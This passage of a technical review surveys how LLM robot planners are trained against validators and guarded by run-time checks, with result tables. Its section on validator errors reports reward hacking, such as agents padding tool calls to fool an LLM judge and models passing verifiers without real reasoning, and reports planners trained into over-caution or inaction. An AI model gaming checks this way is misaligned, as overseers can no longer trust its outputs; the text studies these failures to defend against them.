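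The comparison with conventional planning consists of a few pictured scenes, where a probabilistic roadmap, which links randomly sampled poses, planned a path through each opening separately and left the object badly aligned for the next one. The study does not show how well a conventional planner would do if it planned the whole route at once. The language model also had help from A*, which filled in its path.

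The model received exact coordinates, and nothing in the scenes moved, so the study did not test sensor error, people or moving obstacles. It also did not test three-dimensional motion or physical robots. Sensor error matters especially in tight spaces. In the earlier doorway example, a 1 cm error changed whether a turned robot fitted through the opening.

### Pass-or-fail training for several arms

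Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward in *Collision- and Reachability-Aware Multi-Robot Control with Grounded LLM Planners*. Their planners direct robot arms that pass each box across a grid to its target. No arm can reach the whole grid, so the arms have to cooperate without hitting one another. The BoxNet2D environment checks reach and collisions with hand-written geometry, while the BoxNet3D environment simulates real arm models in a physics engine.

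A plan receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task without violating any constraint and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 for the correct format. Each step beyond the length of an A* plan reduces the reward by 0.1, but a correct plan always receives at least 0.2. The reward is the same whether a plan fails because of a collision, an unreachable target or an unfinished task.

Ji and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, first on A* plans with written reasoning and then with GRPO. The table gives the success rate first for writing the whole plan at once, then for planning one step at a time and seeing the result of each step.

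| Model | BoxNet2D | BoxNet3D |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no special training | 37% / 35% | 11% / 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised training | 34% / 30% | 27% / 39% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, then GRPO | 58% / 68% | 42% / 48% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 45% / 31% | 37% / 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, then GRPO | 87% / 75% | 45% / 53% |

GRPO added 24 to 44 points in BoxNet2D but only 8 to 15 in BoxNet3D. Ji and colleagues attribute the weaker results in BoxNet3D to its more realistic physics. The amount of training data may also matter, because BoxNet2D had 55,000 training scenes and BoxNet3D had 1,800. Because o4-mini is a 2025 model, the comparison with it is a poor guide to how the small planners would compare with current large models.

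The skill carried over to new layouts of the same two-dimensional task. When Ji and colleagues placed the arms at random, the 4-billion-parameter model's whole plan succeeded in 79% of scenes after GRPO, compared with 48% after supervised training alone. When they shifted the boxes and targets to coordinates the model had not seen, the rates were 87% and 43%.

Without the supervised stage, the reward rose by about 0.1 as the models learned the format, and then it stalled. A model learns little from a pass-or-fail reward when nearly all of its plans fail.

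Removing the small penalty for extra steps from the 3-billion-parameter model's training made successful plans about two steps longer and lowered success from 58% to 52%. With the penalty, successful plans were shorter on average than the A* plans. But the A* program kept only the first 20 candidate moves at each step, so its plans were not necessarily the shortest possible.

Ji and colleagues report success but do not break failures down into collisions, unreachable targets and unfinished tasks, so their results do not show how much less often the arms collided.

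### When walls stop the robot

A navigation system may choose the right destination and still steer into a door frame. In such a system, He and colleagues studied the part that outputs short paths and left the planner above it unchanged, so their results concern motion rather than written plans.

In lenient simulators, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and keeps making progress. When He and colleagues changed the simulator so that the wall stopped the robot, the success rates of three existing systems fell from 57% to 30%, from 58% to 25% and from 65% to 52%.

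Their remedy, VeSTA, trains the planner with a version of GRPO that compares candidate paths by trying them in the strict simulator. At run time, a separate critic network scores several candidates and picks one. In training, a path's score includes a penalty of 100 if the path collides, comes within 0.15 m of an obstacle or makes no progress. The ordinary weights run from 0.25 to 10, so a path with any of these faults almost always ranks below a path without them. The penalty is the same for a crash, a near miss at 14 cm and a robot that stands still, and He and colleagues warn that it is not a calibrated model of physical risk.

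The GRPO part compares only two paths at a time, so after standardisation the better path gets an advantage of about +1 and the worse one about −1, whatever the size of the penalty. If both paths collide, the penalty cancels out.

He and colleagues tested the two parts separately on 1,839 simulated episodes.

| Version | Success | Contacts per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 51.5% | 34.0 |
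| With GRPO training | 50.8% | 29.7 |
| With run-time selection | 52.2% | 14.3 |
| With both | 53.6% | 12.7 |

Using a critic to choose among paths at run time reduced contact much more than training the path generator did. The differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. The critic can only choose from the paths it receives, and in logs from an earlier version, only 38% of decisions included a path that made progress without contact. When there was such a path, the system chose one 93% of the time. Better generator training could therefore still help a great deal, although the study did not measure whether GRPO had increased the share of usable paths.

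VeSTA made long jams rare but light contact more common. Episodes with more than 50 contacts per 100 steps fell from 13.4% to 0.3%, while episodes with no contact fell from 66.6% to 57.6%. That trade-off may be worse in a room full of people than in an empty corridor. The average contact rate improved even though light contact became more common, which is a reason to report severe and minor contacts separately.

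### Teaching an arm to keep its distance

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Because it outputs numbers for the joints, a developer can calculate how each number affects the arm's clearance and put that clearance straight into the loss. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, did this for a simulated arm that had to reach a target close to an obstacle:

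$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\,\underset{d<\delta}{\text{average}}\,(\delta-d)^2$$

Here $d$ is the distance from a point on the arm to the obstacle and $\delta$ is a safety margin. Unlike the violation term in PKG-DPO, this penalty changes with the model's output, so it has a gradient. Training requires the obstacle's exact shape, but the trained model uses only camera images.

The average covers only the points inside the margin, so a worse movement can get a lower penalty. A single point 10 cm inside the margin gives a penalty of 100 cm². Adding nine points that are 1 cm inside lowers the penalty to 10.9 cm².

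In the harder of two tests, Wei and colleagues moved the obstacle to a substantially different position that still interfered with the arm's path. An attempt succeeded if the arm kept more than 2 cm of clearance and the hand ended within 10 cm of the target.

| Training examples | Success, imitation only | Success, with clearance penalty | Clearance under 2 cm, imitation only | Clearance under 2 cm, with penalty |
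|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8.3% | 29.0% | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| 80 | 13.5% | 23.3% | 29.5% | 21.0% |
| 120 | 19.0% | 23.0% | 31.0% | 27.0% |

With 40 examples, the penalty improved both safety and accuracy, so the arm did not become safer simply by moving less. With 120 examples, success rose by only 4 points, well within the margin of error. Wei and colleagues suggest that the penalty may begin to compete with what the model already learns from the demonstrations.

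A penalty that was too strong made the arm avoid the target as well as the obstacle. With 40 examples and $\lambda = 4$, widening the margin from 10 to 15 cm reduced close approaches only slightly, from 14.8% to 12.8%, but cut success from 30.0% to 18.3%.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar kind of model on preferences. The robot attempts each task five times, and a program scores every attempt. The best and worst attempts become a preference pair for DPO, which treats the whole series of movements as one answer. The loss has no margin, so the scores only determine which attempts are paired.

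A vision-language model divides the task into stages, and GPT-4o writes cost functions for each stage, for things like collisions and path length. The score for an attempt includes $e^{-\text{total cost}}$ with a weight of 0.01, plus 2 if the task is completed. If the costs are never negative, collision costs can lower the score by at most 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say that their weights make the parts of the score contribute comparably, so the software may scale the costs differently.

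The researchers trained one version of the model for safety, by lowering the threshold for collision costs, and another for task completion. In simulation, the collision rate was 66.5% after supervised training, 59.5% after preference training for task completion and 46.0% after preference training for safety. Training for task completion, which put no special emphasis on collisions, therefore achieved about a third of the total reduction. The success rate rose from 27.5% after supervised training to 37.0% for the safety version and 42.5% for the task-completion version.

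### Motion that a humanoid can follow

Two projects train models that turn a description such as "walk forward and wave" into whole-body movement. In both, the validator is a controller that tries to perform the movement in a physics simulator without falling. The scenes have no obstacles, so this work is further from robot planning, but it tests whether feedback from a controller can make a model's output easier to execute.

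*RL from Physical Feedback* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B to generate each movement as a series of tokens. The main reward is 1 if the simulated robot keeps its balance and stays within an average of 0.5 m of the intended movement, and 0 otherwise. A second program checks how closely the movement resembles a recorded human example. GRPO trains the model using both measures.

The table gives results on one set of test motions. The last column is the percentage of cases in which a retrieval program ranked the correct motion among its top three matches for the description.

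| Training | Followed, simulator used in training | Followed, second simulator | Top-three match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43% | 43% | 49% |
| Imitating only motions the controller can follow | 57% | 41% | 46% |
| GRPO with both checks | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| GRPO without the resemblance check | 91% | 90% | 19% |

Training with GRPO worked much better than imitating a filtered set of examples. But its success rate was 20 points lower in the second simulator than in the first, so the model had partly overfit to the first. The last row shows the same collapse into inaction that Li and Shi found in software agents. Without the resemblance check, the model mostly generated motions that stayed in place, which a controller can follow in any simulator.

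*PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing weights for competing goals by accepting a preference pair only if one movement beats the other on every measure. The measures are how closely the controller could follow the movement, how little the feet slid and how well the result matched the text. Some tests also measure how closely selected joints followed a given path.

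This rule discards many comparisons. Twelve sampled movements give 66 possible pairs. If the three measures were unrelated, one movement would score better on all three in about a quarter of the pairs, so the rule would keep 16 or 17. It would keep fewer when safety and task success conflict.

The study compares DPO with imitating the preferred movements. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the movements to a simulated G1 humanoid, the error in following the given joint paths was 0.595 for the original model, 0.461 after imitation and 0.292 after DPO with an imitation term. When the starting model was a generator already trained on varied joint combinations, the errors were, in the same order, 0.237, 0.234 and 0.224. Preference training thus reduced the error much less when the starting model was already good at the task.

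### Trials on hardware

The narrow-opening and BoxNet tests did not use physical robots. The only plan-level evidence from hardware comes from small trials with robot arms in SVLL and SLoSa, which involved household objects and stacked blocks rather than confined passages.

Both humanoid projects ran their motions on a real Unitree G1. Yue and colleagues show that the robot can perform them but give no success rate. For *PhysMoDPO*, twenty people compared videos of the robot and preferred the trained model's motions to those of two other systems for stability, smoothness and fit to the text. The robot used a different controller from the one in training, so this result is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the training controller's quirks. The videos did not include the version trained only to imitate preferred movements, so viewers could not judge what DPO had added.

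The *GRAPE* arm trials measured collisions directly.

| Training | Collision rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Preferences for task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% |
| Preferences for safety | 29.8% | 54.3% |
| Preferences for efficiency | 58.5% | 51.7% |

The safety version's collision rate was 23.5 percentage points lower than the supervised model's. Training on preferences for task completion alone produced 14.7 points of that reduction, and emphasising collisions accounts for the other 8.8. The efficiency version collided more often than the supervised model, which suggests that rewarding short paths without giving collisions enough weight can increase collisions. The headline 37.44% reduction in collisions is the average of the relative reductions on the real arm (44%) and in simulation (31%).

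He and colleagues tested VeSTA on a four-legged Unitree Go2, counting a trial as successful only if the robot reached its goal without touching anything. The original system succeeded in 16 of 20 hallway trials, 11 of 20 in a bedroom and 6 of 20 between rooms, while VeSTA succeeded in 19, 13 and 9. Over all 60 trials, success rose from 55% to 68%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 31. Nobody walked through the test area during the trials. The robot used both the trained generator and the run-time critic, so the trials do not show how much of any improvement came from training.

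## Validator errors, over-caution and checks at run time

Training changed the paths that the VeSTA robot proposed, and a critic screened those paths before the robot moved. A developer who relies on training alone goes without that screening and depends on the validator that supplied the penalties. The planner may learn to satisfy the validator without meeting the physical requirement, or learn errors caused by the validator's missing rules or wrong scene data. It may also become too cautious to finish its tasks, or fail on a new robot or site.

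### Satisfying the check without meeting the requirement

LAD-VF, the prompt-rewriting method, checks driving plans against rules in temporal logic. One rule requires a robot that observes a pedestrian to eventually stop. Yang and colleagues paraphrase this as always stopping after seeing a pedestrian, but "eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that hits the pedestrian and stops a minute later obeys the rule, so a planner trained using this rule would get no penalty for the collision.

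Training makes such gaps more dangerous because it moves the planner towards any plan that scores well. Suppose that in a difficult scene 98.9% of a planner's plans are bad and the validator catches them, 1% are bad but pass by mistake, and 0.1% are good and pass. The validator judges 99% of the plans correctly. With a penalty of 1 for each caught plan and $\beta = 0.1$, caught plans become about 22,000 times less likely relative to passing ones under the formula for the best model. Almost all of the trained planner's plans then pass, but about 90% of them are bad. The effect is worst where good plans are rare, as they are in narrow openings.

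Software agents have learned to exploit validators. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that filled its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the language-model judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained on logic problems produced answers that passed the check but avoided the reasoning it was meant to test.

No published study appears to report the same behaviour in a robot planner. Wan and colleagues found demonstrations of it in language models on reasoning tasks but none in robot control models. The nearest case is the humanoid motion generator that mostly stayed in place when it was rewarded only for motions a controller could follow. The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, because a study that trains and tests with the same validator, as Mahmud and Wang's did, can't detect the problem.

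### Missing rules and wrong scene data

In SLoSa, the robot arm failed to complete some plans that the symbolic validator had accepted, because the validator had no rules about reach or placement accuracy. Training therefore could not penalise such plans. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal rules do not cover every real-world hazard.

Wrong scene data can have a similar effect. If the training maps overstate the width of every opening by 3 cm, the planner learns to enter openings that are 3 cm too narrow. Random errors would do less harm, since they make some openings look wider and others narrower. No published study appears to have traced a trained planner's failures to wrong scene data.

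### Too cautious to finish the task

Penalties alone can teach a model to do nothing, as Li and Shi found with software agents. Safe-Align had a milder effect on household planners. It made Mistral 7B's plans safer but less often successful. The two Llama models' success rates barely fell, so this loss isn't inevitable.

False rejections can also make a planner too cautious, for example by teaching it to avoid passable doorways. One remedy is a less conservative validator. Wan and colleagues describe PARC, which works backwards from the goal to find starting states and plans guaranteed to reach it without a collision. Its estimate of these states and plans is tight enough to keep some plans that pass through a narrow gap. Developers can detect over-caution by testing planners on narrow but passable openings and reporting completed tasks alongside violations.

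### A new robot or site

Yang and colleagues tested whether planning methods developed for a driving robot would work on an indoor delivery robot and a robot arm. They compared a planner fine-tuned with DPO on verification feedback against an unmodified model using prompts optimised by LAD-VF. For the new robots, they changed the task descriptions and rules but kept the wording of the optimised prompts. They scored each method by the share of safety rules its plans satisfied.

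| Method | Driving robot | Delivery robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the rules | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with worked examples | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on verification feedback | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The fine-tuned planner lost 27 points on the delivery robot and 15 on the arm, while the optimised prompts lost 2 and 5. Each robot had only 20 tasks, and the paper lists two rules for the delivery robot and one for the arm. The arm scores of 0.75 and 0.85 therefore differ by two plans (15 and 17 out of 20). The delivery scores correspond to 25 and 35 checks out of 40, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance, although two checks on the same plan are not independent.

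The methods may also have used different models. The optimised prompts ran on GPT-4o, but the paper does not name the model behind the fine-tuned planner. The original version of the fine-tuning method used Llama 2 7B, and a weaker starting model could explain some of the difference. The worked-example prompts had another advantage because people wrote new examples for each robot. All the scores come from checks of written plans, so they don't measure physical safety.

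In a larger test, *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 plans from ten PDDL domains. The model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems in those domains, but for none of 500 problems in two other domains. Further training with rewards from VAL did not help. The reward was also flawed, because an unreadable plan scored higher (0) than a readable plan with an unmet precondition (−0.1). The researchers ran each version only once, and the model was very small. Large general models do much better with unfamiliar names and problems.

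Transfer doesn't always fail this badly. In the planning system SELP, fine-tuning on drone tasks raised the share of robot-arm plans that obeyed the user's command from 81.4% to 87.2%. Fine-tuning on arm tasks raised the share for drones from 77.8% to 86.6%. SELP also enforced its rules at run time in both cases. Fine-tuning on the same kind of task as the test worked better, reaching 93.6% and 95.2%. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recommends measuring a model's reliability again after every move to a new machine, since earlier results apply only to the conditions that produced them.

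### Checking plans and commands at run time

A run-time check can apply to a complete plan, each action as the model writes it, or each command before it reaches the motors.

*SPINE* (Ravichandran, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to plan missions for a wheeled robot, such as finding out why communications failed after a storm. The validator checks that each action has the right form and that the current map contains a path to its target. If an action fails, GPT-4 receives a description of the error and tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the system prompts the user for help. When the robot explores beyond its map, it moves only as far as its sensors detect a clear path.

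Ravichandran and colleagues removed random parts of the map and compared mission success with and without the validator. It helped more as the map became less complete, but each result averages only four trials. In one simulated mission, the robot was supposed to inspect several communication towers but declared the mission complete after finding damage at the first. A check on paths can't catch this error.

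**Constrained decoding.** *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) checks each action before adding it to the plan. A language model first translates the user's command into temporal logic by writing 20 paraphrases and ten formulas for each. The system keeps the largest group of logically equivalent formulas. A program then tests whether each proposed action leaves some way to satisfy these formulas. If not, the program sets that action's probability to zero and the planner chooses again. For example, if a drone must visit the orange room before the black room, the planner cannot choose the black room first.

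In *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026), a language model writes a drone's whole mission as a list of commands. A separate program checks each movement against an altitude range and a horizontal boundary around the take-off point. The program changes an out-of-range altitude to the nearest permitted value and cancels any command that would cross the boundary. The planner can then revise the mission, but the mission may still fail because of the cancellation.

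Correcting one command can make the next one dangerous. Suppose a plan has a drone climb to 12 m and fly over an 11 m tree, but the altitude limit is 10 m. The filter lowers the climb to 10 m, and the drone would then fly into the tree because the filter checks only altitude and the boundary. Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in simulation but did not report success or violation rates.

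*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) adds a collision guard to existing navigation systems without retraining them. The guard blocks a forward step if the depth cameras show less than 5 cm of clearance, or if the robot has already failed to move forward from the same position and heading. It then looks for a clear direction within 90 degrees, turns the robot that way, moves it one step and returns control to the navigation system.

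Each system ran on 1,839 simulated episodes in which walls stopped the robot instead of letting it slide along them. The table shows the results with and without the guard.

| Navigation system | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 50.5% → 57.4% | 29.1% → 39.2% | 18.1 → 3.2 |
| ETPNav | 41.5% → 52.2% | 28.3% → 37.9% | 21.1 → 3.0 |
| OmniNav | 31.4% → 60.7% | 16.2% → 27.0% | 18.7 → 7.1 |
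| StreamVLN | 27.7% → 50.1% | 22.8% → 29.7% | 201.5 → 6.8 |
| CMA | 12.1% → 24.7% | 9.3% → 12.7% | 299.8 → 6.3 |

The guard raised success mainly by freeing robots that kept pushing against the same obstacle. It often freed them only after a first contact, so many of the additional successes involved contact. For StreamVLN, successes with contact rose from 4.9% to 20.4% of all episodes. When the simulator let robots slide along walls, the guard left success almost unchanged but raised contact-free success by 4 to 12 percentage points in the four systems tested.

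A guard can also be too cautious. A version that stored eight depth images instead of using only the latest one reduced contact further, but lowered ETP-R1's success rate from 57.4% to 55.2%. Pham and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms from obstacles that had left the camera's view. To limit such problems, the standard guard lets the robot proceed after three consecutive depth warnings, so it can't guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. The researchers did not test the guard on a physical robot. Their measure of contact comes from the simulator's map of passable ground and does not include force or damage.

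### What a run-time check can guarantee

A check is sound if it never accepts a plan or command that breaks the requirement it covers. Suppose a robot keeps proposing plans until one passes. If a fraction $q$ of its proposals are bad, and the check wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of bad plans and wrongly rejects a fraction $r$ of good ones, the share of executed plans that are bad is

$$\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)(1-r)}$$

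If the check is sound, $a$ is zero and so is the share of executed plans that are bad, provided that some good plans pass. This holds however badly the model was trained, because the check acts on what the model proposes. With an unsound check, the share depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. If $a$ is 5% and $r$ is zero, 31% of executed plans are bad when 90% of proposals are bad, but only 0.6% are when 10% of proposals are bad.

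Samani and Atkeson illustrate the difference with a 2023 block-stacking experiment. GPT-4, acting as a judge, accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and 54 of 55 valid ones, so 41% of the plans it accepted were invalid. A symbolic validator would have rejected all 45 invalid plans. Newer judges may do much better, but a judge does not provide the same guarantee unless it never accepts an invalid plan.

The guarantee also depends on what the check can sense. Pham and colleagues replaced the guard's depth and movement tests with the simulator's own map while keeping the same escape moves. For ETP-R1, collision steps fell from 3.2 to 0.2 per episode, and contact-free success rose from 39.2% to 61.3%. A real robot has no such map, so glass, a hidden ledge or a person stepping through a doorway can make a command unsafe even when the check's calculations are correct.

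The rules must also be correct, because constrained decoding enforces them even when they are wrong. SELP translated 98.0% of drone commands and 95.2% of arm commands into correct rules. Of its 500 drone plans, 24 did not obey the command. If translation was equally accurate on these 500 tasks, mistranslation could explain at most about ten of the 24 failures. Correct translations would still not prevent collisions, because SELP's rules concern the order of actions and not the robot's path.

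### Why train the planner as well

Xu and colleagues argue that run-time checks leave a weak planner unchanged, so it keeps making errors that take time and computing power to repair. In SLoSa, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 59% to 70.5%. If each attempt were independent, this would reduce the average number of attempts per accepted plan from 1.7 to 1.4. In practice, failures cluster on difficult tasks, so some tasks would need many more attempts. Even the best SLoSa planner failed on 24% of tasks, and Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the validator at run time.

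SELP tested training and constrained decoding separately and together. The training consisted of copying efficient plans that obeyed the rules, without penalties or preference pairs.

| Version | Drone plans that obeyed the command | Planning time | Arm plans that obeyed the command | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.2% | 1.2 s | 3.0% | 3.3 s |
| Training only | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
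| Constrained decoding only | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| Both | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Constrained decoding blocks forbidden actions, but without training the planner completed only 84.6% of drone tasks, compared with 100% when the two were combined. Adding training also cut planning time by more than a third and average drone mission time by 40%.

Training may be even more useful when the robot can't safely repair its plan. For example, a robot that picks up a hot pan and then finds every surface full has nowhere to put it down. A filter can stop the robot from moving but can't clear a surface. A trained planner could learn to clear one before picking up the pan.

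Navigation systems often lack good alternatives too. Pham and colleagues examined moments shortly before a collision and looked for a safe option that the system had scored almost as highly as its chosen action. For the systems whose scores they could read, such an option existed in only 0.4% to 4.0% of cases on the main test. Choosing again from the same list would therefore rarely help, so the guard has to turn the robot and let the system plan again.

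### Combining training with run-time checks

A developer can use the validator's penalties to train the planner, then check each plan against the latest map before the robot starts. A simpler geometric check at the motor-control level can use current sensor readings to stop movements that have become unsafe. If a plan fails, the planner should receive the reason and retry a limited number of times. If those retries also fail, the robot should stop safely or ask for help.

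The motor-level check can also operate during training. Wan and colleagues describe a simulation by Thumm and Althoff in which a robot arm learned to work beside a person. A safety layer allowed an action only if the arm could stop before the person could come within its range. The layer also improved the arm's learned behaviour, because serious collisions no longer cut training episodes short.

If a run-time layer corrects the planner's unsafe movements, the developer should base the penalty on the original proposal rather than the corrected movement. Otherwise, a dangerous proposal may earn the same reward as a safe one, and training does little to make the planner's proposals safer.

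Rejected plans from daily use can become new training pairs, but some of those rejections will be mistakes. The developer should first recheck the rejections with better data, such as a more accurate map made afterward, because training on false alarms would make the planner more cautious without making it safer.

### Testing with a different validator

If the same validator trains and tests a planner, the test can't detect plans that exploit the validator's errors. Wan and colleagues suggest also scoring the planner with validators that weren't used in training. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 90% under the training validator but only from 58% to 70% under the others. The gain under the other validators is 12 points, or 40% of the apparent 30-point gain.

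The test validators should also make different kinds of errors. If the training validator checks clearance only at sampled points, a swept-volume check can find collisions between them. A second physics simulator can reveal movements that work only in the first, as it did for the humanoid robot. Adding another language model as a judge may help less. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same property, so combining their predictions could not remove the error.

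The run-time check should differ from the training validator for the same reason. In the difficult-scene example, the training validator accepts almost all of the trained planner's bad plans, so running it again before execution would stop almost none of them.

Some of the test plans also need labels from people or physical trials. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring the validator's error rate on plans from both the start and the end of training, using the same labelling method each time. A rising error rate would suggest that the planner has moved towards plans that the validator misjudges. Developers should also record the planner's proposals before any filter changes them, so that they can measure the planner's performance separately from its performance with the validator. In the block-stacking experiment, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid, but 88 were valid after revisions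 based on the symbolic validator's feedback.
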